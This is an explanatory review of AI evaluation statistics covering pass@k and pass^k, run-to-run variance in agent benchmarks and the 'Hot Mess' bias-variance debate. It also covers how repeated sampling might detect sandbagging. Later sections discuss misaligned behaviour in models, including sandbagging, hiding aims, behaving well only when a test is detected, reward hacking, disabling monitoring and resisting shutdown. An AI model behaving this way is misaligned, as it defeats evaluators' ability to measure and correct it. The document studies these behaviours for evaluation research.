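Researchers call the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs pass@k, and the chance that all $k$ runs succeed pass^k. Pass@k became standard for programming tasks, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work that needs consistent results. If $n$ runs of a task include $c$ successes, the estimates are

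$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right],\qquad \text{pass}^k=\mathbb{E}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks. The fraction in pass^k is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. It may seem simpler to raise the observed success rate to the power $k$, but that overestimates reliability. With three runs of a task that succeeds half the time, cubing the observed rate gives 25% on average, twice the true figure.

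*Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, treats the two metrics as upper and lower bounds on performance. A wide gap between them indicates that a model can complete a task sometimes but not consistently.

For dangerous capabilities, pass@k usually matters more. Someone who wants a working cyberattack can run a model twenty times and keep the attempt that works. This assumes they can tell which attempt works. If checking each attempt took a month in a laboratory, the single-run success rate would be a better guide to the risk.

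Safeguards need a high pass^k, because one failure may be enough to cause harm. A model that refuses a dangerous request in 99% of runs has only a 37% chance of refusing 100 independent attempts in a row.

Pass@k can also overstate ability, because it counts lucky guesses as successes. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten runs. Occasional success is evidence of a skill only if luck is unlikely to produce it, as when a program passes a long list of tests.

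### How reliable are current agents?

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 office tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked the company's records at the end of each run, so an agent couldn't pass just by reporting success.

| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
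| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of solving each task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. But the tasks it solved every time account for about 71% of its successes, so its results are closer to those of the steady model. For Qwen3.8-27B, that share is 21%, although it solved 89% of the tasks at least once.

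Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency with a single number:

$$C=1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the observed success rate on task $t$ and $T$ is the number of tasks. The steady model scores 1 and the erratic model 0. A model that always fails also scores 1, so the number is useful only alongside accuracy. It is also too generous when runs are few: with five runs per task, the erratic model would score 0.2 on average.

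Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy improved much more than overall reliability across 15 models released over 24 months. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, resistance to disturbances, and the quality of the model's stated confidence. They leave safety violations out of the score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

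### Stable scores can hide unstable tasks

Methods with similar average scores can differ greatly in how much those scores vary. The May 2026 revision of *ReasonBENCH* compared ten reasoning strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and separately compared twelve models given direct prompts. Each strategy and each model was run 30 times on each of six benchmarks, which ranged from number puzzles to sonnets. The paper reports two kinds of noise. Run noise is the variance between runs of the same benchmark, rescaled so that benchmarks can be compared. Global noise measures how unevenly a system performs across benchmarks.

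| System | Average score | Run noise |
|---|---|---|
| Graph of Thoughts | 0.34 | 1.86 |
| Reflexion | 0.31 | 4.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.38 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.35 | 3.94 |

The Graph of Thoughts strategy combines partial solutions, while Reflexion has the model criticise its failed attempts and try again. Their averages are close, but Reflexion has more than twice as much noise between runs. On a question-answering benchmark, the best strategy beat the second-best strategy in only 77% of paired runs, so a researcher who ran each strategy once could easily pick the wrong one.

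Potatmitis and colleagues then tried to reduce the variation. Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised average scores but left the variation unchanged, and more reasoning effort didn't reduce it either. A better way of judging partial solutions did help. Some strategies explore several lines of reasoning and use a model to decide which to continue. On a number puzzle where a program can make that decision perfectly, replacing the model with the program raised scores and made them more stable. Some of the instability therefore came from judging progress badly, not from an unreliable ability to take the next step.

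Run noise in the total score doesn't identify fragile tasks, because flips on different tasks partly cancel out. The erratic model's score would have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points on a benchmark of ten tasks but only 1.6 points on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, even though the model would be equally unreliable on each task in both.

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *AgentLens*. Their benchmark has 16 programming jobs in which a coding agent works with a simulated user. Each job has one version with a neutral user and one with a rude user, making 32 test points. They ran GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, five times with the same configuration. Its overall quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But on the automatic checks of its work, 15 test points passed every time, one failed every time and 16 changed between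 runs. The average pass rate was 72.5%, the share of test points that passed in all five runs (pass^5) was 47%, and the share that passed in at least one (pass@5) was 97%.

Of those 16 test points, three passed in only one of the five runs and four passed in four, so the observed success rates weren't all close to 50%. Five runs are also too few to measure each success rate precisely, since a task with a true success rate of 90% has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs.

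### Gains that vanish when researchers repeat the test

On small benchmarks, random flips can move the total enough to look like progress. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition often used to test reasoning models, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models with 20 random seeds each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most severe variation on the smallest benchmarks.

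They also retested published training methods under standard conditions. The OpenRS developers had used reinforcement learning to train three models from a small reasoning model and reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks. Over ten seeds, the original model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, and the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. Lucky seeds may not fully explain the reported gains, because hardware and settings also affect scores. Moving one of the OpenRS models between computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8%.

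One method, DeepScaleR, did hold up. It was trained from the same original model and averaged 37.0%, but most of its gain seems to have been in reliability. On AIME 2024, it beat the original by 9 points in single runs but by only 0.2 points in pass@10, so the original could already solve about as many of the problems when given ten attempts at each. On AIME 2025, the advantage shrank less, from 4.4 points to 2.2. The model s1.1, trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, showed the opposite pattern on AIME 2024. Its advantage over its own starting model grew from 5.7 points in single runs to 13.5 in pass@10, which suggests that it had learned to solve new problems.

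Fragile competence in a dangerous skill could therefore be an early warning, because further training might make the skill reliable. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with rewards for completed office tasks, its average success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, still far below the 89% of tasks it had solved at least once before this training. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k does not predict or limit what training will achieve.

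Larger benchmarks reduce the problem of irreproducible gains but don't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

### When the test itself is unstable

A task's result can also change between pass and fail because of something outside the model. In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) ran coding agents at temperature zero on 50 web projects, each a series of 20 tasks. Between two runs of the same model, the first-attempt result changed on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). For another model, it changed on 104 of 820 (12.7%). The causes they found in their logs included an agent contacting a server that hadn't finished starting, a slow connection pushing a step past its time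 limit, and the computer listing files in a different order.

These figures overstate how many tasks are individually unstable. If an agent fails a task twice, it skips the rest of the project, and every skipped task counts as a failure. One unlucky early step can therefore change the results of up to 17 later tasks.

The comparison also isn't purely between identical runs, because in one run of each pair a diagnostic tool helped the agent after a failed first attempt. Yang and colleagues argue that this can't affect first attempts, but when the tool rescues a task, the agent can attempt the next one, which it would otherwise have skipped. In one project, a single rescue gave the agent access to eight more tasks. Results also varied in the projects where the tool was switched off, which provide cleaner evidence. In one of these, the share of tasks solved within two attempts fell from 50%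 to zero between runs.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested possible causes of variation between runs separately on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. One agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks in at least one of ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

When three smaller open models ran without random sampling and with batch-invariant inference, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two models, from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but fell for the other, from 22.2% to 16.6%. Each model still solved fewer tasks consistently than it did in an average run. Since the models' calculations no longer varied, the remaining differences between runs presumably began in the environment, for example in the timing of a screenshot. In a separate test on stronger models, cosmetic changes to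 the desktop lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%, but had no significant effect on GPT-5 or Kimi 2.5.

An unclear task can also make success vary, because an agent may interpret it differently in each run while the checking program accepts only one interpretation. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the checking program required, without giving away the solution.

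| Model | Average success, original | All three runs, original | Average success, clarified | All three runs, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 68.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 73.1% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 55.5% | 38.2% |

Every model became more reliable, but mostly because it succeeded more often overall. The gap between average and three-run success is a better measure of how much outcomes vary. It narrowed from 9.0 to 5.8 points for Claude and from 12.2 to 10.5 for GPT-5, but widened from 15.1 to 17.3 for Kimi. Unclear instructions caused failures in this test, but they explain only a small part of the variation in GPT-5's results and none in Kimi's.

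Faults in the test software can be mistaken for weakness in the model. Kimi K2.6 came last in Podivilov and colleagues' ranking, with a score of 28.1, but a review of its transcripts traced most of its tool failures to a parsing bug at the company that served the model. A persistent bug like this lowers scores in every run, so consistent failure doesn't prove that the model lacks a skill. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) attributes a model's score of 0.10 in all three runs of an expenses task to a fixed failure, but the repeated score alone doesn't show whether the model or the test was at fault. Other faults affect only some runs, such as a crash that Podivilov and colleagues traced to a conflict between simultaneous tool calls.

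A judge that makes random mistakes can make a reliable model look erratic. If it mislabels 5% of outputs, a model that always succeeds has a 64% chance of receiving at least one failing label in 20 runs. Potatmitis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variation between their runs may come from the model that graded one of their six benchmarks. Judge error is a less likely explanation for the unstable test points in AgentLens, because those results came from automatic checks.

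### Telling the causes apart

To separate these explanations, an evaluator can repeat or change one part of the test while keeping the rest fixed.

| Possible cause | What to try | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge error | Grade the same saved output several times | The label changes |
| Faulty test software | Submit a known correct solution repeatedly | It sometimes fails |
| Variable tools or network | Reset the environment and replay recorded tool responses | Flips become rarer |
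| Ambiguous task | State the pass criteria in the instructions | Flips become rarer |
| Guessing | Compare the success rate with that of random answers | The rates are similar |
| Fragile skill | Control the other causes and sample with new seeds | Flips remain |

Li and colleagues took several of these precautions. They reset the records before every attempt, kept attempts from affecting one another, and removed tasks with broken tools or ambiguous goals. The large gaps that remained are therefore better evidence of fragile skills than the flips in WatchPoint. However, a language model plays the customer and may phrase its replies differently in each run, so one other source of variation remains.

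Sometimes an unstable environment and a fragile skill both cause the variation. On average, about 80% of the failures in Li and colleagues' tests involved trouble with tools. Agents failed to recover from an error or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes continued as if the action had worked. A slow server may trigger such a failure, but a competent engineer would wait and try again. Evaluators should remove these disturbances if they want to know the most a model can do, but include them about as often as they occur in real use if they want to know whether people can depend on it.

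## Are the failures of reasoning models mostly random or mostly systematic?

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way on every run, while one that pursues no goal consistently should fail differently from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study how AI models will fail as they become more capable. They found that when models reasoned for longer, a larger share of their error varied between runs. From this they inferred that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. The finding about length is fairly solid, but the inference is much weaker, partly because of what their measure counts as random.

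### Splitting error into bias and variance

The measure comes from statistics, where researchers train the same kind of model many times and compare the predictions. Bias is the error of the average prediction, and variance is the scatter of individual predictions around that average. Hägele and colleagues instead run one trained model repeatedly.

One version of their calculation uses the Brier score, the squared distance between a model's answer and the right one. Each answer becomes a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. If $y$ is the list for the right answer, $f$ the list from one run and $\hat f$ the average over all runs, then

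$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-f\rVert^2}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\lVert y-\hat f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat f-f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Suppose two models answer a question with four options, and each is right in 40% of runs. A wrong answer has a squared distance of 2 from the correct one, so both models have an average error of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The first model gives the same wrong option in the other 60% of runs. Its squared bias is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, which leaves a variance of 0.48. The second model spreads its wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options, so its squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48 and its variance is 0.72.

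Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, which gives 0.4 for the first model and 0.6 for the second. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

| Behaviour over many runs | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 40%, one wrong option 60% | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Right 40%, three wrong options 20% each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
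| Guesses evenly among all four | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Same wrong option every time | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 99%, one wrong option 1% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

The last two rows show that error-incoherence can be high even when a model always makes the same mistake. If a model only ever gives the right answer or one particular wrong answer to a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. A model that makes that mistake in 1% of runs therefore scores 0.99.

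For coding tasks, the researchers apply the same calculation to each unit test, an automatic check of one piece of the program's behaviour. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model passes the same half of the tests in every run, and 0.5 if it passes each test in half of the runs. Pass^k also distinguishes these two patterns.

### Longer reasoning goes with more variance

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. These models are all well behind current ones. The tests covered graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), and software problems (SWE-bench Verified). They also included questionnaires about AI risk, with questions such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. The researchers ran each question at least 30 times.

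On the science and knowledge questions, some of the variation came from changes in the prompt. Each prompt began with a few sample questions, and the researchers combined results from ten different sets of samples, each run three times. But the coding tasks and questionnaires repeated identical prompts, and the trend with length appeared there too.

To measure that trend, the researchers sorted questions by average reasoning length and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. On the coding tasks, where they counted an agent's actions, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more gently. On the science questions, Qwen3's error-incoherence had nearly the same level and slope at every model size, although the larger versions were more accurate.

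The questionnaires provide the most direct evidence about safety. On one question about being disconnected, which the researchers chose as an example because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every run. When the researchers removed the answer options, they had no right answer from which to measure bias, so they converted the free-text answers into embeddings and measured how widely these scattered. The scatter also generally grew with reasoning length.

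Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain the trend. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the runs of each question at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, though the two halves were about equally accurate.

That comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the scatter. A question may allow a short plausible argument for only one option and long plausible arguments for three. Long runs would then give more varied answers whichever model produced them. A model might also reason for longer and answer less consistently when it doesn't clearly favour one option.

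In the closest thing to a controlled test of length, however, the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, and accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that larger budgets give a model more chances to backtrack and correct itself. A long trace is still a warning sign that the answer may change on another run, but making a model reason for longer doesn't seem to make its errors more random.

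Averaging several runs had a larger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected in theory, averaging $E$ runs divided the variance by $E$ and left the bias unchanged. For the second model in the example above, averaging ten runs would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.072 and the error from 1.2 to 0.55. Error-incoherence would fall from 0.6 to 0.13, so most of the remaining error would be systematic. Averaging is rarely possible for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't undo a sent email or a deleted file and try again.

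### Larger models are not consistently more random

The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose as size increased, with a lot of noise. As models grew, bias fell at about the same rate in every question group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. Across both benchmarks, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

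The researchers repeated the test with two other open model families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On the hardest knowledge questions, error-incoherence again rose with model size for Gemma but not for Llama. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) points out that Gemma's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups. RobertM considers it selective for the paper's abstract to emphasize that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings".

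The fall on easy questions fits Tan and colleagues' finding that self-consistent errors make up a growing share of mistakes in larger models. Faulty answer keys could also contribute. Hägele and colleagues assume the keys are correct, but if a key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer appears to have a consistent bias. As a model improves, questions with wrong keys account for more of its remaining measured error.

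Two other experiments favour the view that more capable systems are more random, but neither measures variation between reruns. In one, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves in steps towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. The networks ran at temperature zero from 4,096 starting points, so the variance describes differences between starting points.

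The other was a 2023 survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single consistent goal explained their behaviour. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on consistency. These rankings reflect how eleven people understand those words, and provide little evidence about how language models fail.

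### How the choice of formula affects the result

Most of the published multiple-choice results use a second version of the decomposition, which measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the Brier score:

$$\text{error}=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)}_{\text{variance}},\qquad \bar f[c]\propto\exp\big(\mathbb{E}\,\ln f[c]\big)$$

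Here $\bar f$ is a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. When a model answers with a single letter, every other option has a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is infinite, so the researchers replace each zero with about 10⁻¹².

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), published in October, re-examined this calculation and found a serious side effect. Multiplying such tiny numbers puts nearly all of the average on the most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias disappears and all of the error counts as variance, however rare the errors are. The paper gives these approximations, where $p_{\text{right}}$ is the share of runs with the right answer, $p_{\text{top}}$ is the share with the most common answer, and $L$ is a constant:

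$$\text{error}\approx(1-p_{\text{right}})L,\qquad \text{bias}^2\approx(p_{\text{top}}-p_{\text{right}})L,\qquad \text{variance}\approx(1-p_{\text{top}})L$$

The two example models scored 0.4 and 0.6 with the Brier score, and they score about 0.67 and 1.0 with this formula. The second model's bias is almost zero because its most common answer is right, even though it gives that answer in only 40% of runs.

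This makes the results on size harder to interpret. Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a hard question in 35% of runs and one particular wrong answer in the rest. A larger model gives the same two answers, but is right in 55% of runs. The larger model makes fewer errors, and they are all the same error, but error-incoherence rises from 0.54 to about 1, or from 0.35 to 0.55 with the Brier score. Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with both formulas, but both ratios can rise just because the model is right more often, so the agreement doesn't rule out that explanation.

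The problem applies to the open model families, which answered with single letters. For the main results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, the researchers instead had each model state a probability for every option so that it could express uncertainty. But a model that didn't know the answer and assigned 25% to each option in every run would have no variance, so its error-incoherence would be zero and its ignorance would look like a systematic mistake.

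Error-incoherence also depends on the sampling settings. The Qwen3 models ran at a temperature of 0.6. At temperature zero, with one fixed prompt, almost all of the variance would disappear and the remaining errors would count as bias, even though the model would be the same. A claim that a model's failures are mostly random therefore means little without the formula, the answer format and the temperature.

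### Accidents or wrong goals?

In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues give an example of the kind of failure they expect. An AI intends to run a nuclear power plant, but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They argue that if such accidents are more likely than the determined pursuit of an unintended goal, researchers should worry relatively more about mistakes in what developers train models to do. One example is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well by exploiting flaws in how its developers measure success.

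This recommendation depends on dividing bias further, into the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe the second gap was negligible in their tests, but they worry that it would dominate in settings with badly chosen objectives as variance and the first gap shrink. Their experiments therefore don't measure the failure they say deserves more attention.

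RobertM objects that a ratio doesn't measure the size of either part. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has very high error-incoherence, but it could still pursue harmful goals. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper who proposed the hot mess theory in 2023, replied under the critique that this would be a much better position. On that view, a wrong goal in such a model would vary between copies and over time, so the copies would be less likely to work towards it together.

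That answer works for errors that scatter in many directions, but the formula can also give a high score to errors that are all the same. An agent that disables its monitoring software in one run out of a hundred, always in the same way, scores 0.99, the same as the last row of the table. Thousands of copies of that agent would produce many identical acts of sabotage. The calculation also doesn't weight errors by severity, so a wrong answer about chemistry can count as much as an answer in favour of resisting shutdown.

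A broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent by this measure. RobertM takes this as a sign that the technical meaning of "coherence" has little to do with the ordinary one, and Sohl-Dickstein accepts the example. It only slightly weakens a study of capable models, but it shows that low error-incoherence is not evidence of a goal. Most of the bias in a knowledge test presumably comes from learned misconceptions, and RobertM makes a similar point about the small networks in the optimisation experiment, which failed because they lacked ability.

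The two disagree most sharply about deception. RobertM argues that the paper basically assumes away models that hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model fits the framework well, because it would consistently produce an outcome its developers didn't want, which would appear as bias. That holds if the model acts on its aim during the test. But if it behaves well whenever it detects a test, it makes no errors there to divide into bias and variance. A model could also vary its behaviour deliberately. One commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, as a poker player does when bluffing, and that such play would count as incoherent under this measure.

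Another commenter made a better case for the paper than the paper itself does. A model with strong planning ability and a wrong goal should choose the same action whenever it faces the same situation, so its failures should be consistent. A model whose errors vary from run to run is therefore less likely to have both. Even so, the commenter called the results only "extremely weak evidence" that highly advanced systems will fail through confusion rather than scheming. This seems about right, since the tests measured wrong answers and failed code far more than harmful plans.

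Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect random failures. Language models are dynamical systems, in which each step of output leads to the next, and only a tiny share of such systems reliably optimise a fixed goal. RobertM included a rebuttal in which Claude Opus 4.5 points out that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training finds them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, since developers have to work hard for every useful property. But developers are working hard to make models pursue goals reliably, because customers want agents that can carry out long tasks without losing track.

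### What the researchers changed

In its first reply, posted under the critique, the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. This property is separate from how many errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single transcript fit together. The team also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

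In a longer follow-up reply, Sohl-Dickstein announced changes to the blog post and apologised for its haste, but defended the paper. He said error-incoherence had an extremely robust link with task length and a complex one with intelligence.

The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where the original abstract had "incoherence". The revised blog post calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence", and describes the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. It adds that the framework needs well-defined right answers, which limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives.

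The revised abstract still states that larger models are more incoherent in several settings. It also retains the broader forecast, which suggests a future in which AIs sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. That forecast goes well beyond the measurement, which the new name describes accurately.

### Evidence from other tests

Several later studies emphasise consistent failure instead. *MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark of mortgage applications, gave models two sets of documents for each question. A Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to answer wrongly on the second set when it had got the first wrong as when it had got the first right. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a Mistral model. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

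The ratios don't establish that, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model errs in 1% of runs on 80% of the questions and in 50% of runs on the rest, with each error independent of the others. An error on one version would make an error on the other about seven times as likely, which is roughly the figure for GPT-5.5, even though this model has no fixed false belief about any question.

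*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) avoids part of this problem by sampling each input repeatedly. It tested models on simple tasks that they almost always get right, each generated by filling different values into a template. The rare failures were concentrated on a few values, and became more concentrated with more samples. The paper calls such failures systematic, meaning that an evaluator can predict which inputs will cause them. An input that fails in 30% of runs would fit that description, even though most of its error could count as variance under the Brier score. Both kinds of result can therefore be true of the same model.

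Results from agents more directly challenge the idea that failures become more random as tasks get harder. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models repeatedly on identical tasks and counted how many different sequences of actions each produced. Overall, more consistent behaviour was associated with more correct answers. On the hard tasks, however, this relationship reversed for three of the four models under lenient grading. The paper attributes most of the consistent failures to agents that committed confidently to a wrong answer.

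Both random and systematic failures appear in *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which ran each task three times and measured how closely an agent followed a standard sequence of tool calls. This measure varied least between runs on tasks that always succeeded and most on tasks with mixed results. Tasks that always failed fell in between, which the paper interprets as agents consistently taking the wrong path. But an evaluator couldn't classify an individual task this way, because all three runs followed nearly the same path in 25.4% of the cases that always failed and 23.1% of the mixed cases.

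Even where failures vary from run to run, the variance share doesn't identify their cause. A March 2026 post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, distinguishes an agent that loses track of a safety-relevant fact during a long task, one that never looks for the fact, and one that takes the fact into account and acts harmfully anyway. It proposes repeating the fact just before the decision and, separately, giving the agent a way to ask for more information. Failures that persist through both changes would point to a problem with the agent's values. The post predicts that such cases are rare but reports no data. Testing that prediction would require changing what the agent knows when it acts, and rerunning the same prompt doesn't change that.

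## Can repeated sampling reveal strategic behaviour?

Rerunning one prompt can't reveal whether a model is behaving strategically, because both strategic and honest models can give either consistent or varied answers. There is also little direct evidence. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested many ways to detect sandbagging, but few measure how much results vary across repeated runs, and most use models that researchers instructed or trained to underperform. Research on strategic deception in general has the same limitation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed seven assessments and found that most relied on scenarios that prompted the deception or strongly guided the model towards it. None of the seven adequately separated strategic reasoning from learned chat patterns.

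An evaluator can learn more by changing the prompt or the network and checking whether the outcomes change by more than they do between identical runs.

### Why the spread under one prompt doesn't reveal intent

Suppose a model gets the same biology question wrong in all 50 runs. A model with a settled plan to hide its knowledge would do this, but so would one that had learned a misconception. If the model gets the question wrong in only 20 of the 50 runs, it may have hidden its knowledge only in runs where its reasoning included the possibility of a test. A model with an unreliable grasp of the subject could produce the same split.

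Spread across runs would still be useful if strategic failures were stable far more often than honest ones. Suppose that 1% of failures are strategic, and that 90% of strategic failures and 50% of honest ones are stable across runs. A stable failure would then have only a 1.8% chance of being strategic, up from 1%. These rates are hypothetical, and the real ones are unknown.

Researchers also describe the pattern they expect from deception in different ways. *AI Deception* (2025) argues that deception must be reproducible and persist across contexts, unlike random error. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) calls deception a "strategic inconsistency", unlike hallucination, which it describes as consistently wrong, and guessing, which varies unsystematically. In its example, a model correctly answers "Intel", then changes to "AMD" when a cue in the prompt favours that answer. The two descriptions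 are compatible, because a model can follow a cue reliably and still answer differently when the cue is absent. But an evaluator who reruns only one version of the question can't detect the cue's effect.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. Cacioli told the small model Llama-3-8B to underperform on 2,000 ten-option questions and sampled five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. On average, only 47.4% of the samples for a question matched its most common answer, which an evaluator looking at single questions could easily take for confabulation. Across the whole test, however, the answers clustered strongly on the middle letters. In greedy runs, the model chose option E 51% of the time, and 50% of the time after Cacioli rotated the options so that every letter had different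 content. Cacioli took repeated samples only under the instruction to underperform, so there is no figure for honest answering to compare with the 47.4%.

Rerunning a whole test can reveal slightly more than rerunning one question. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in a single conversation, and scores about 80% when it tries and 40% when it sandbags. If it sandbags in a quarter of conversations, its average score is 70%. Its scores would fall into two clusters, with a standard deviation of about 18 points, compared with about 5 if its errors were independent. The clusters would show that errors within a conversation have a common cause, but that cause could be a broken tool or an early misreading of the instructions rather than sandbagging.

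Models may well sandbag inconsistently. *Ablations for “Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming”* found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, could not sandbag consistently without written reasoning. Reading the traces can therefore help, but the motive a model states isn't always its real one, as the self-preservation sentences in the blackmail study showed.

### Comparing prompts that do and don't look like tests

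A strategic model has a reason to behave differently when it thinks someone is testing it. An evaluator can look for this difference in three steps:

1. Write two versions of a task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use.
2. Run each version many times under the same settings.
3. Check whether the difference between the versions is larger than run-to-run variation would produce by chance.

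The variation between runs of the same version is the noise floor. If a model fails in a share $p_1$ of runs of one version and $p_2$ of the other, with $n$ runs of each, the difference between the observed rates has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Suppose the true failure rates are 10% in ordinary use and 16% in the apparent test. With 50 runs of each version, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points, more than the difference itself, and the evaluator would detect the difference only about one time in seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs

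$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times0.2244}{0.0036}\approx 490$$

runs of each version. A rise in the failure rate from 20% to 70% would need only about a dozen.

The two versions differ in wording, which also affects honest models, so there are wording effects to rule out as well as random variation. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) gave three small models the same questions under different instructions. Qwen-2.5-7B mostly did not follow the instruction to underperform. On 500 law questions, it got about 18 wrong that it had answered correctly under the ordinary prompt, but it got 21 right that it had missed, so its accuracy rose slightly. An evaluator who counted only the 18 new errors might have suspected sandbagging.

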